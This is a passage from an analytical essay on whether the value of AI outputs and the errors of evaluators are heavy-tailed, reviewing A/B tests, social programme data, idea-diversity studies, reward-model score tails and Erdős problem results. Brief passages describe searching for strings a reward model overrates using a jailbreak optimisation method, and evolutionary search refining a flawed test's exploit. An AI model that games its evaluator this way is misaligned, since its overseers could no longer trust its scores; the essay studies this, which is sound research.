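A company with a limited number of users must decide whether to test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. Azevedo and colleagues prove that the answer depends on whether the tail index is above or below 3, if the average idea is slightly harmful and tests are small. They also give a short argument for that number:

1. A test on n users has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the company adopts an idea only if it scores at least five standard errors above zero. It will then almost certainly catch every idea whose true effect exceeds seven.
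2. The value per idea tested is therefore roughly the integral of δ · δ^(−(α+1)) from 7σ/√n upwards, where δ is the true effect. This is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).
3. If the company splits N users evenly among k ideas, then n = N/k, and the total value is proportional to k^((3−α)/2).

When α is below 3, the exponent is positive, so testing more ideas increases the total even though each test becomes less accurate. For example, doubling the number of ideas raises the total by 41% when α = 2. When α is above 3, a company with few users should concentrate on a handful of ideas. At α = 5, doubling the number of ideas halves the total.

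For Bing's estimated index of 1.15, this rule predicts that testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise the total gain by 18.4%. The full model in the 2018 paper gives 18.49%. The later version that the blog post quotes gives 17.05%, close to what the rule gives for an index of 1.31. These figures assume that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. The 2018 paper also estimates that a test on one million users captures 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. So if Bing had enough ideas, it would gain about 15 times as much from 20 small tests as from one large one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) draw the same practical lesson in the journal version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*.

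When value is normally distributed, the advice reverses, and one large test can be worth more than many small ones. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) consider a firm with 1,000 business units and an idea expected to cut revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise per unit has a standard deviation of 30 points. From their formula, a test on 10 units captures about 3% of the value of perfect information, a test on 100 captures 62%, and a test on all 1,000 captures 95%. If the firm can spare 100 units, testing one idea on all of them is worth about twice as much as testing ten such ideas on ten units each. A small test is worth little because its result is almost never strong enough to overcome the low expectation and change the decision.

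Anyone with a fixed budget for evaluating AI outputs faces the same trade-off. But a cheaper evaluation of an AI output often uses a different evaluator, such as an AI judge instead of an experiment, whereas a smaller A/B test makes the same measurement with fewer users. The smaller test's errors are still roughly normal, but the Bing data don't show that this holds for a different evaluator.

### Health, education and other social programmes

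The best-known data on the value of social programmes come from global health. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* describes Toby Ord's 2013 review of cost-effectiveness estimates for about 100 health interventions in developing countries. The median intervention prevented 5 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness or death, per $1,000. The mean was 23 DALYs, and the top 2.5% of interventions averaged 250, about 50 times the median. The top 20% of interventions would do about 80% as much good as all of them together.

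A Pareto distribution with α = 1.16 and a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.68 fit that 80/20 split equally well. The ratio of mean to median doesn't distinguish them either. It is 4.0 for the Pareto, 4.1 for the lognormal and 4.6 in Ord's data.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article in 2023, wanted to know whether Ord's pattern holds in other fields. The main datasets he found look surprisingly alike:

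| Interventions | Number | Average of top 2.5%, relative to median | Relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, developing countries (Ord's data) | 107 | 52 | 11 |
| Public health, United Kingdom | about 200 | 120 | 15 |
| Social policies, United States (beneficial ones) | about 300 | 68 | 16 |
| Education, low- and middle-income countries | 41 | 220 | 20 |
| Climate policies | about 20 | 18 | 8 |

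The samples are too small to show much about the extreme tail. The top 2.5% is about three interventions in Ord's data, five in the British data and one in the education data. Rank plots of the best 20 or 30 interventions have slopes of about 0.6 for education, 1.0 for health and 1.8 for climate policy. The plots are straight enough to fit a Pareto, but a lognormal would fit too. A Pareto with an index of 0.6, as in the education data, would have an infinite mean, which is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. Todd says the distributions look closer to lognormal than normal, and that they might be power laws.

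Narrower categories show less inequality. Among American criminal justice reforms, the top 2.5% have a benefit-cost ratio about three times the mean, and among American school programmes about six times. The best of 19 tactics for getting people to vote produced 3.2 times as many votes per dollar as the median tactic. Some of this may be chance, because smaller samples contain fewer outliers, but part of the spread in the broader lists probably comes from differences between fields.

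The American social policies also provide data on harm, which Kokotajlo and Oprea expected to be heavy-tailed. About 70 of the 370 policies, or 19%, made people worse off. The worst of these were about 18 times as harmful per dollar as the average harmful policy, which is close to the ratio between the best beneficial policies and the average beneficial one. The typical harm was smaller than the typical benefit, and the average policy did good.

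### How much of the spread is real

These estimates contain far more error than Bing's, and nobody knows how that error is distributed. According to the economist Eva Vivalt, whom Todd quotes, the typical study of a development programme differs by almost 100% from the average of similar earlier studies. Several of the programmes at the top of a cost-effectiveness table are therefore probably there with estimates that were too high.

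Todd cites a calculation by the researcher Greg Lewis showing that if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with true cost-effectiveness, the top interventions are about half as good as they look. Todd repeated the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 and found a fiftyfold reduction. The lognormal model of multiplicative error gives roughly similar answers. If the logarithms of measured and true value have a correlation of 0.9, an intervention measured at 50 times the median typically has a true value about 24 times the median. With a correlation of 0.5, its true value is typically only 2.7 times the median.

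Later scrutiny of two leading interventions shows the error more concretely. In the original health data, insecticide-treated bednets saved 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with bednets at just under $5,000 in some countries. If a life is worth 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of the original estimate. Deworming had one of the highest estimates, at 333 DALYs per $1,000. Reviewers found many errors in that figure, and GiveWell now thinks deworming is about as cost-effective as bednets, mostly because it might raise people's incomes later in life. Todd thinks most of the fall in the bednet estimate is regression to the mean, though donors have also used up some of the best opportunities.

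GiveWell still ranked both among the most cost-effective programmes it knew of. So the first estimates were inaccurate, but using them still led to good programmes, which is a reasonable success for someone choosing one candidate from a hundred.

After these corrections, Todd estimates that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and probably nearer 3, compared with 8 to 20 times in the data. He also notes that the studies leave out advocacy and basic research, whose effects are hard to measure but which have included many of philanthropy's greatest successes. He guesses that including them might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10. In a survey of global health experts, the median expert thought the best charity was about 100 times as cost-effective as the average one.

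He also separates differences that someone could have known in advance from those that appeared only later. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal, but every ticket had the same expected value beforehand. An evaluator judging drafts can't exploit differences that no one could have known in advance.

### Effect sizes that look normal

Some sceptics about heavy tails point to AidGrade's large dataset of international development studies. It records effect sizes, usually in standard deviations of the outcome each study measured. These effect sizes are roughly normally distributed, with a slightly heavier tail on the positive side.

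Todd replies that effect sizes do not measure benefit per dollar. A treatment that cures 20% of people of the common cold has the same effect size as one that cures 20% of people of cancer. Costs also vary by orders of magnitude, and in the datasets he checked, dividing benefit by cost widened the spread.

This is a good reply for a donor, but it weakens the case for using cost-effectiveness data as evidence about AI outputs. Dividing by cost can create a heavy tail on its own. If every programme did the same amount of good and costs were spread evenly between $0 and $100, benefit per dollar would have a Pareto tail with index 1, because a few programmes would cost almost nothing. Someone who generates a thousand answers to one prompt pays about the same for each and judges them all on the same outcome, so neither of Todd's two extra sources of spread is present. The nearly normal effect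 sizes may therefore be the better comparison.

Outputs from an open-ended prompt may differ widely. A thousand proposals for useful medical research could include one about colds and another about cancer, with very different costs to carry out. Measuring effects in standard deviations also leaves little room for extreme values, since no school programme raises test scores by 20 standard deviations. Vivalt found an average prediction error of 0.18 standard deviations against an average effect of 0.12, so noise may be hiding part of the shape of the distribution of true effects.

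### Citations, patents and profits

Most scientific papers attract few citations and most patents earn their owners little, while a few of each do enormously well. These proxies for the value of ideas cover research directly, but a tail index for citations or patent income would not be a tail index for V, even with millions of observations and no measurement noise.

Papers that already have many citations tend to get more, because researchers tend to find papers through the reference lists of other papers. Suppose every new paper cites ten earlier ones, and the chance of citing a given paper is proportional to its existing citations plus ten. Citation counts then develop a Pareto tail with index 2, even if every paper is equally good. Papers also get more citations if they are in a large field or provide a method that many others use, and a refuted claim can collect many citations from people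 who refute it. Some of these effects reflect usefulness, but a researcher still can't infer the distribution of quality from the distribution of citations.

Profits can exaggerate or understate differences in value. If two companies invent nearly identical devices and one captures 95% of the market while the other gets 5%, the first company's patent earns 19 times as much for a device that is hardly any better. Profits understate the difference if one invention is worth $10 million to society and its owner captures 90% of that, while another is worth $10 billion and its owner captures 1%. The second is a thousand times as valuable but only about 11 times as profitable. A proof or safety technique that everyone may copy might earn nothing.

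Revenue has the same weakness in online experiments. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) mentions a Bing test of how to display advertisements that led to $100 million of additional revenue in the United States, and adds that ideas worth millions are relatively rare. The test shows that one small change can be worth a great deal to the company. The revenue figure doesn't show how much of the $100 million was a benefit to users or advertisers and how much was a transfer from them to Microsoft.

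### From human ideas to AI outputs

All these data describe ideas that people had already thought worth pursuing, whereas a batch of raw AI outputs has had no such screening. Engineers had to code a change to Bing before anyone could test it, and in some areas about 20% of the changes failed an offline check and never reached an A/B test. Health programmes needed a backer to pay for a trial.

If value has a Pareto tail, an accurate filter changes how many candidates a user needs but not the tail index. If earlier filtering kept the best 1% of ideas, the best of 1,000 survivors is as good as the best of 100,000 unfiltered ideas. With α = 1.31, someone who expected the same from 1,000 unfiltered outputs would overestimate the best of them by a factor of about 34. If value is lognormal, filtering also makes the tail look lighter, because the survivors come from further out, where the curve is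 steeper.

The filters may not have been accurate, however. Azevedo and colleagues report preliminary evidence that Bing's offline checks barely predict A/B test results, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as those that passed. People who run experiments at Bing say they are poor at judging ideas in advance. If that is generally true, the ideas before and after filtering are more alike than they seem, but a human reading AI-written proposals might also be a weak evaluator.

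Outputs from one AI system answering one prompt are also likely to vary less than these samples, much as criminal justice reforms vary less than American social policy as a whole. The 1,466 changes to Bing came from many engineers, and the social programmes came from many countries and institutions over decades. Azevedo and colleagues say their results may be representative of other large, established online products, but warn against extending them to newer products or to anti-poverty programmes. An AI system proposing changes to a search engine would match their data fairly closely. For alignment research or mathematics, the Bing index is at most a reason to take very heavy tails seriously.

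## Whether AI outputs include rare, exceptional ones

All the outputs in a batch from one AI system come from the same probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Some possible answers may be worth a thousand times the typical one, but the user is unlikely to see them unless the model gives them a noticeable probability. If a model produces such an answer once in 10 billion samples, only about one in 10,000 batches of a million samples will contain it, and value will look light-tailed in the rest.

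### Samples that resemble each other

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues compared MBA students with language models at inventing products to sell to college students for $50 or less. They turned each idea into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured a set's diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so a set of identical ideas would score 0.

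| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with a different random persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The bottom row matters most for best-of-n selection, because independent samples are usually drawn from separate sessions. Within a session, the model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas because they are part of its input, but across separate sessions it keeps returning to the most probable ones. Even when o3-mini generated many ideas per session, a disproportionate number were desk organisers.

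Increasing the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea by only an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell by about a fifteenth. The distance was still falling at 1,000 ideas, so a much larger batch might cover most of what the students thought of.

The missing ideas may not have been worth having. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less willing potential customers were to buy the product. Similarly worded outputs can also differ in value. Two proofs can differ in one line, with one correct and the other worthless. Repetition therefore probably wastes more draws when the user wants new ideas than when they want a correct proof or a fast program.

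Varying the prompt can make outputs more diverse. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used ten models to generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics, either from the topic alone or from the topic and eight papers. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less diverse than ideas generated without papers. But when they pooled ideas from different sets of papers, the ideas were 10% to 18% more diverse than those generated without papers, for four of the five ways of choosing papers. These figures are for models from 2025. The 2026 versions of the same models generated more diverse ideas without papers, which eliminated the average advantage of using different sets of papers.

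Training can also narrow the range of outputs. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely, usually with the aim of raising the average reward. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.2, for an average of 0.208. Training that made every output earn 0.25 would raise the average but lower the expected best of 1,000 outputs from almost exactly 1 to 0.25.

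Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this loss is hard to reverse. Once the best outputs become rare enough, training seldom samples them and so has nothing to reinforce. For a reward R between 0 and 1, they replace the average with

∫ ln P(R > τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The derivative of ln p is 1/p, so a small increase in a rare event's probability raises ln p by much more than the same increase in a common one's. In practice, the method splits one unit of credit at each reward level equally among the sampled outputs that exceed that level. Suppose one of five outputs earns a reward of 0, three earn 0.5 and one earns 1. Getting from 0 to 0.5 then earns an output 0.125 in credit, and getting from 0.5 to 1 earns another 0.5, whereas ordinary training would value the two steps equally.

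They tested the method on making programs run faster, among other tasks. Two standard training methods left the model copying the program it was supposed to improve. With the new objective, the best of 1,024 outputs ran 7.7 times as fast as the original. Speed is a real measure of value, so this is better evidence than a rating. However, we can't tell the shape of the tail from a best-of-1,024 figure, because the speed-up could be a one-in-a-thousand event or close to what the model usually achieves.

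### The upper tail of reward scores

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, directly examined the tail of the proxy score U, rather than true value, across repeated samples. They took two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model completed each one 5,000 times, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the completions. Most of the score distribution had an irregular shape, but the top 20% closely followed a truncated normal distribution (a normal distribution cut off below some point). Nine more partial answers, from randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems, showed the same pattern on visual inspection.

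The observed scores fell almost on a straight line when plotted against those that a truncated normal predicts, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. This is strong evidence against a Pareto tail but weaker evidence against an exponential one, because scores with an exponential tail would still reach an R² of about 0.98 on such a plot.

If the normal fit held arbitrarily far into the tail, going from a thousand completions to a million would raise the expected top score by only about 1.6 standard deviations. But 5,000 completions are too few to show whether the fit holds at one in a million. If one completion in 100,000 received an enormous score, a sample of 5,000 would contain none of them 95% of the time. All the completions of a partial answer also share the same opening, and pooling completions from many openings can produce a heavier tail than any single opening has, if the spread of scores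 varies enough between openings.

None of this measures the tail of true value. When a user only wants the correct answer to a competition problem, V is either 0 or 1, and most of the variation in reward scores is unrelated to it. Where value does vary widely, the reward model's scale can hide the variation. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of outputs, so the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers one output to the other. Such a score may behave more like the logarithm of value than like value itself. If value doubled with each extra point, normally distributed scores would imply lognormal value, which is heavy-tailed.

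### What ratings of ideas can show

A rating from 1 to 10 has a more obvious limit, because it caps the score of even the best idea. Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate ideas from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, and took the average. With their best method of choosing papers, ideas averaged 5.9, so no idea could score more than 1.7 times that average, however much good it would do. Raising significance from the lowest rating to the highest adds only 2.25 points, and an ambitious idea may lose some of those points through a lower feasibility rating.

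The rating also doesn't show how much value a point represents. If each point doubles an idea's value, an idea rated 10 is worth 512 times as much as one rated 1, and normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points correspond to a lognormal distribution of value whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1. If each point represents the same amount of value, the best idea is worth at most ten times as much as the worst. Both cases produce the same ratings, so to distinguish them, researchers would have to ask how many times better one idea is than another, or carry the ideas out and measure the results.

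Terwiesch and colleagues paid more attention to the upper tail than most such studies do, because a company that develops one product cares more about its best idea than its average one. They compared 200 ideas that students had produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, 100 of which came from a prompt that included six successful earlier ideas. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities from 0 to 100%. The results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because GPT-4 came out in 2023.

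The students' ideas averaged 40%, and GPT-4's averaged 46%, or 49% with the six examples. GPT-4 was ahead at every quantile, and its lead was largest in the top fifth. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

Higher average ratings, rather than a heavier tail, explain most of GPT-4's share of the top ideas. The spread of ratings was similar in all three pools. If ratings in each pool were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference in averages alone would put about 32 GPT-4 ideas in the top 40. The measure also can't show whether any idea is worth 50 times the typical one, because the maximum score, for an idea everyone would definitely buy, is only about twice GPT-4's average.

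Some of the spread is also noise. To check whether GPT-4 was just better at pitching, Terwiesch and colleagues had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and asked a new panel to rate both versions. The average rating hardly changed, so pitching doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage. But the correlation between the ratings of an idea and its rewritten version was only 0.53. No rater saw both versions, so this resembles splitting users into two halves in an A/B test, and it suggests that only about half of the variation in ratings reflects the idea itself. An idea rated 20 points above average is probably only about 11 points better than average.

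In economics, AI systems compare less well with the best human work. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 papers that AI systems wrote without human help for a University of Zurich project with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Two language models, fine-tuned on past publication decisions, read a short summary of each paper's idea and estimated the probability that it was exceptional, meaning good enough for a top economics journal. The average probability was 47% for the human ideas and 17% for the AI ideas, a gap of 2.23 standard deviations. Another language model rated the papers' execution out of 5. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea quality and execution.

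The comparison is harsh on the AI papers, because journals had already selected the human papers and nobody had selected the AI ones. For best-of-n, the seven papers matter more than the average gap. They are about one in 130, so someone with a perfect evaluator would need around 600 AI papers for a 99% chance of getting at least one as good. That would make a batch of several hundred worthwhile. But language models produced all the scores, so some of the seven may have scored well only through error. A paper slightly better than the median journal article is also not nearly exceptional enough to justify generating a million. And many of the AI papers resemble each other in method, with 74% relying mainly on difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between affected and unaffected groups, versus 24% of the human papers.

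Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to find sensible ideas that researchers are unlikely to propose. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a clustering algorithm groups these into 273 recurring building blocks.
2. One model learns which blocks tend to appear together in a paper. This gives a score for coherence.
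3. Another learns which blocks belong together in a researcher's body of work. A combination that fits no group of researchers gets a high score for unavailability.
4. The sampler scores all 3,353,896 combinations of three blocks, with a weight of 0.7 on unavailability and 0.3 on coherence, and keeps the top 300. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes each one up as a research idea.

The resulting 300 ideas covered more distinct directions than 300 from Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even when those models could see all their earlier ideas and try to vary them. Human experts rated the sampler's ideas about as highly, on average, as those from the strongest competing method. Artiles and colleagues also built a version from papers published before 2025. The combinations it ranked in the top 1% appeared in 2025 papers about 36 times as often as expected by chance. This shows that the scores can predict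 what researchers will publish, but not that they can predict which ideas will be exceptionally valuable.

Greater variety at the same average quality should raise the value of the best idea, but the size of the gain depends on the tail of the value distribution and can't be determined from average ratings. Suppose the sampler raises the number of truly distinct ideas in a batch from 30 to 150, and a perfect evaluator picks the best one. If value is normally distributed, the best idea improves by about 0.6 standard deviations. If value follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the best idea becomes 2.2 times as valuable.

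### Building on earlier results

Unlike best-of-n, evolutionary program search changes the distribution of candidates as it runs. A language model modifies the best programs found so far, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the highest-scoring ones become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Artiles and colleagues list it among systems that use language models to propose, implement, evaluate and refine candidate discoveries.

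A user with a perfect evaluator can generate 1,000 candidates in different ways. If the user draws them all independently and their values are standard normal, the best is worth 3.2 on average. If the user instead runs 100 rounds of ten, and each candidate differs from the previous winner by a standard normal amount, each round adds about 1.5 and the final winner is worth about 154. But changes to a good program usually make it worse. If they lower its value by 2 on average, and the user keeps the old winner whenever none of the ten beats it, the final winner is still worth about 8.

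The steps in this example have thin tails, yet the search reaches values that independent sampling would practically never produce. An exceptional program from AlphaEvolve is therefore not evidence that the model's raw outputs have a heavy tail. The example also assumes that improvements never run out, but a real program can only get so fast. If the test has a flaw that a program can exploit, the search will also refine the exploit round after round.

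The test between rounds is essential. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make 100 product ideas bolder twice, with no selection in between, many converged on the same features, particularly scents, and the diversity of the set fell to 0.575.

Li and colleagues, who fitted the normal tails to reward scores, also tested a method that falls between independent sampling and evolution. With 1,000 samples per problem, it generates eight openings and completes each one 65 times. It then fits a normal tail to each opening's scores, predicts which opening would produce the highest score, and uses the remaining 480 samples to complete that one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the small Llama model's best scores added up to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for ordinary best-of-1,000. This gain in reward score doesn't establish that more of the answers were correct.

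### Open problems and proof checkers

Mathematical outputs can be checked much more strictly. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements so precisely that a computer can verify proofs of them. Many of the runs checked with Lean have used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These problems had become an informal test of AI mathematics by the time Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

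A correct proof may be rare without being valuable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues applied a proof-search agent to all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were clearly settled. Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed.

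The new benchmark is meant to make a pass more meaningful by using problems judged important in advance. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. The chosen problems became 68 Lean statements, and a system passes by proving or disproving one. Five AI systems had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

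Astra's success rate of 3% is close to the earlier agent's 2.5%, but its successes are probably worth much more, because Bloom had excluded the obscure problems. At $300 per attempt, the run cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per success, which is a low price for a result worth publishing in a good journal. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small variation on existing methods can solve even a famous problem, so the solution may contain few new ideas.

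A single attempt per problem is weak evidence of what a thousand attempts would achieve. If Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each would solve about 95% of them, for at most $2 million. If it could reliably solve two problems and had no chance on the rest, the extra attempts would add nothing. The actual case is presumably somewhere between these two.

Other people soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, counted 17 solved with or without AI by October 29, 2026. Many of them were solved at once when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month. Extreme selection could explain a batch that size, but so could a stronger model, a larger budget or a better search.

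Announced successes are harder to interpret, since companies seldom say how many problems they tried. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems from an internal version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If that leaves out failed attempts, the true cost per success could be many times higher. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloom called the results big news. The model had also written its proofs in a formal language, but none of the ten had been peer reviewed. A mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered.

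An episode from October 2025 shows why that last check is needed. An OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, and Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found existing solutions in papers Bloom hadn't known about. A proof checker would have accepted these correct solutions, but they were worth far less than new ones.

Harder problems also tend to be more valuable, which thins the tail of value among the ones that AI solves. Suppose the value of open problems is Pareto with index α, and a system's chance of solving a problem of value w is proportional to w^(−β). The chance that a random problem is worth more than v and the system solves it is then proportional to

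∫ w^(−α−1) · w^(−β) dw, for w from v upwards,

which is proportional to v^(−(α+β)). If α is 1, and a problem worth ten times as much is ten times less likely to yield, the solved problems have a tail index of 2. A better model can make the tail heavier by reducing β, even if the problems themselves stay the same. To estimate this index, researchers would need to know how much each solved problem was worth, and two solutions, or even 17, are too few for that.

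## How heavy evaluators' errors are, and how selection has fared

Even if a few outputs are worth a thousand times the typical one, the user needs an evaluator whose errors aren't large enough to rank worse outputs above them. Measuring an error requires the true value or a second measurement to compare against. Scientists have collected second measurements for decades, so the best-documented errors are those of experiments, the evaluators people usually trust most.

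### Experiments

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. For every pair, Bailey divided the difference between the two measurements by their combined uncertainty:

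z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

If errors are normal and researchers state their uncertainties correctly, z should exceed 5 about once in 1.75 million pairs.

| Field | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Fitted tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
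| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never | none |

The tail indices come from Student-t distributions, which fitted the data far better than the other distributions Bailey tried. An index of 1 gives a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Bailey estimates that individual measurements have slightly heavier tails than the differences between them, with indices from 1.5 to 2.8 across the four fields.

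Averaging over many participants doesn't remove an error that affects a whole study. The largest inconsistency in the medical data concerned fever after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, probably because the trials studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently. Some errors are plain mistakes, as when one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram for water that actually had about 31.

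Errors like these make a high score much weaker evidence that an idea is good. Suppose one idea in a thousand is worth five standard errors more than the rest, which are all equally good. With normal errors, an idea that scores 5 has a 99.6% chance of being one of the better ones. With Student-t errors of index 2, as in nuclear physics, the chance is about 5%. At a score of 10 it falls below 1%, because an ordinary idea can get such a score through a large error almost as easily as a good one can.

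Light tails are possible but hard to achieve. Bailey found a tail index of about 10 for measurements of physical standards, such as length and mass, by the six national laboratories that contributed most to comparisons of standards. The same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as measurements of mercury in salmon, had an index of about 2.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone who tests every candidate on the same equipment. An error that shifts all the scores equally doesn't change which candidate wins, and Bailey cites studies of repeated measurements on one instrument that found tail indices between 3 and 9. Errors like these are still heavy-tailed enough that they would eventually defeat selection among candidates whose value is light-tailed, but not among ideas with a tail index near 1.2, like those at Bing.

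However, the Bing estimate assumed that each test had normal noise of a known size. If the errors in A/B tests were about as heavy-tailed as the disagreements between medical studies, around four of Bing's 1,466 tests would be off by more than ten standard errors, which could account for part of the apparent tail of value. Bing's errors are probably lighter-tailed than that, because it ran all its tests on one platform and the researchers discarded those that showed signs of a fault. But nobody can confirm this from the standard errors alone, because they leave out the mistakes that Bailey's comparisons reveal.

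### Reward models

A reward model can score thousands of outputs quickly, so the tail of its scores is easy to measure, but the tail of its errors is harder. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The researchers plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which fits a Pareto tail at many cut-offs and should give a stable estimate if the tail is Pareto.

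Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for text generated by Llama both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The result for Llama's text matters more because users choose among plausible answers, not random strings.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated, using an existing optimisation method for bypassing chatbots' safeguards. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama would generate that string about once in 10^582 attempts, so best-of-n selection would never find it.

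Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the score, not of the error. Heavy-tailed errors could in principle still produce a light-tailed score if large errors always cancelled large values, but the researchers think this is unlikely. The same limitation applies to the normal tails that Li and colleagues later fitted to scores from Skywork-Reward-V2.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, came closer to measuring evaluators' error by scoring correct and incorrect answers separately. All incorrect answers to a mathematics problem have the same value, so differences among their scores are error. They used six recent reward models and a public collection with 10,000 answers to each problem.

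For incorrect answers scored by Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 23% of the problems, a Student-t distribution on 27%, and a skewed normal distribution on 43%. Allowing for skew thus improved the fit much more than allowing for heavier tails. In 12 of the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, the incorrect answers' scores had a shorter tail on the high side than on the low side. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer, so errors that produce very low scores do little harm.

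These tests mostly reflect the bulk of the distribution, so they could miss a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, but their results agree with the earlier measurements. None of these studies has found a reward model with a clearly heavy upper tail on ordinary text. Experiments, however, have heavy-tailed errors in every field Bailey examined, even though they seem more trustworthy.

Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed a way to use such measurements in *Best-of-Tails* (2026). According to Gui and colleagues, the method applies a Hill estimate to the reward scores, then moves between optimistic selection, which relies on the highest score, and pessimistic selection, which treats it more cautiously. Hsu, Lei and Chen reason, in Yano and colleagues' summary, that optimism works when rewards are light-tailed and caution is necessary when they are heavy-tailed.

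But you can't tell from scores alone whether a heavy tail comes from value or from error, and Yano and colleagues point out that selection can keep improving under heavy-tailed rewards if the very high scores come from correct answers. Gui and colleagues tested whether a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, could predict where limiting n would help. It did no better than chance. A measure that also used the answers' correctness predicted these cases almost perfectly. Gui and colleagues couldn't run Best-of-Tails itself on the same data, so this is only indirect evidence against it.

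### AI judges of research ideas

Research ideas have no answer key, so the best available comparison is with experts' opinions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings of novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

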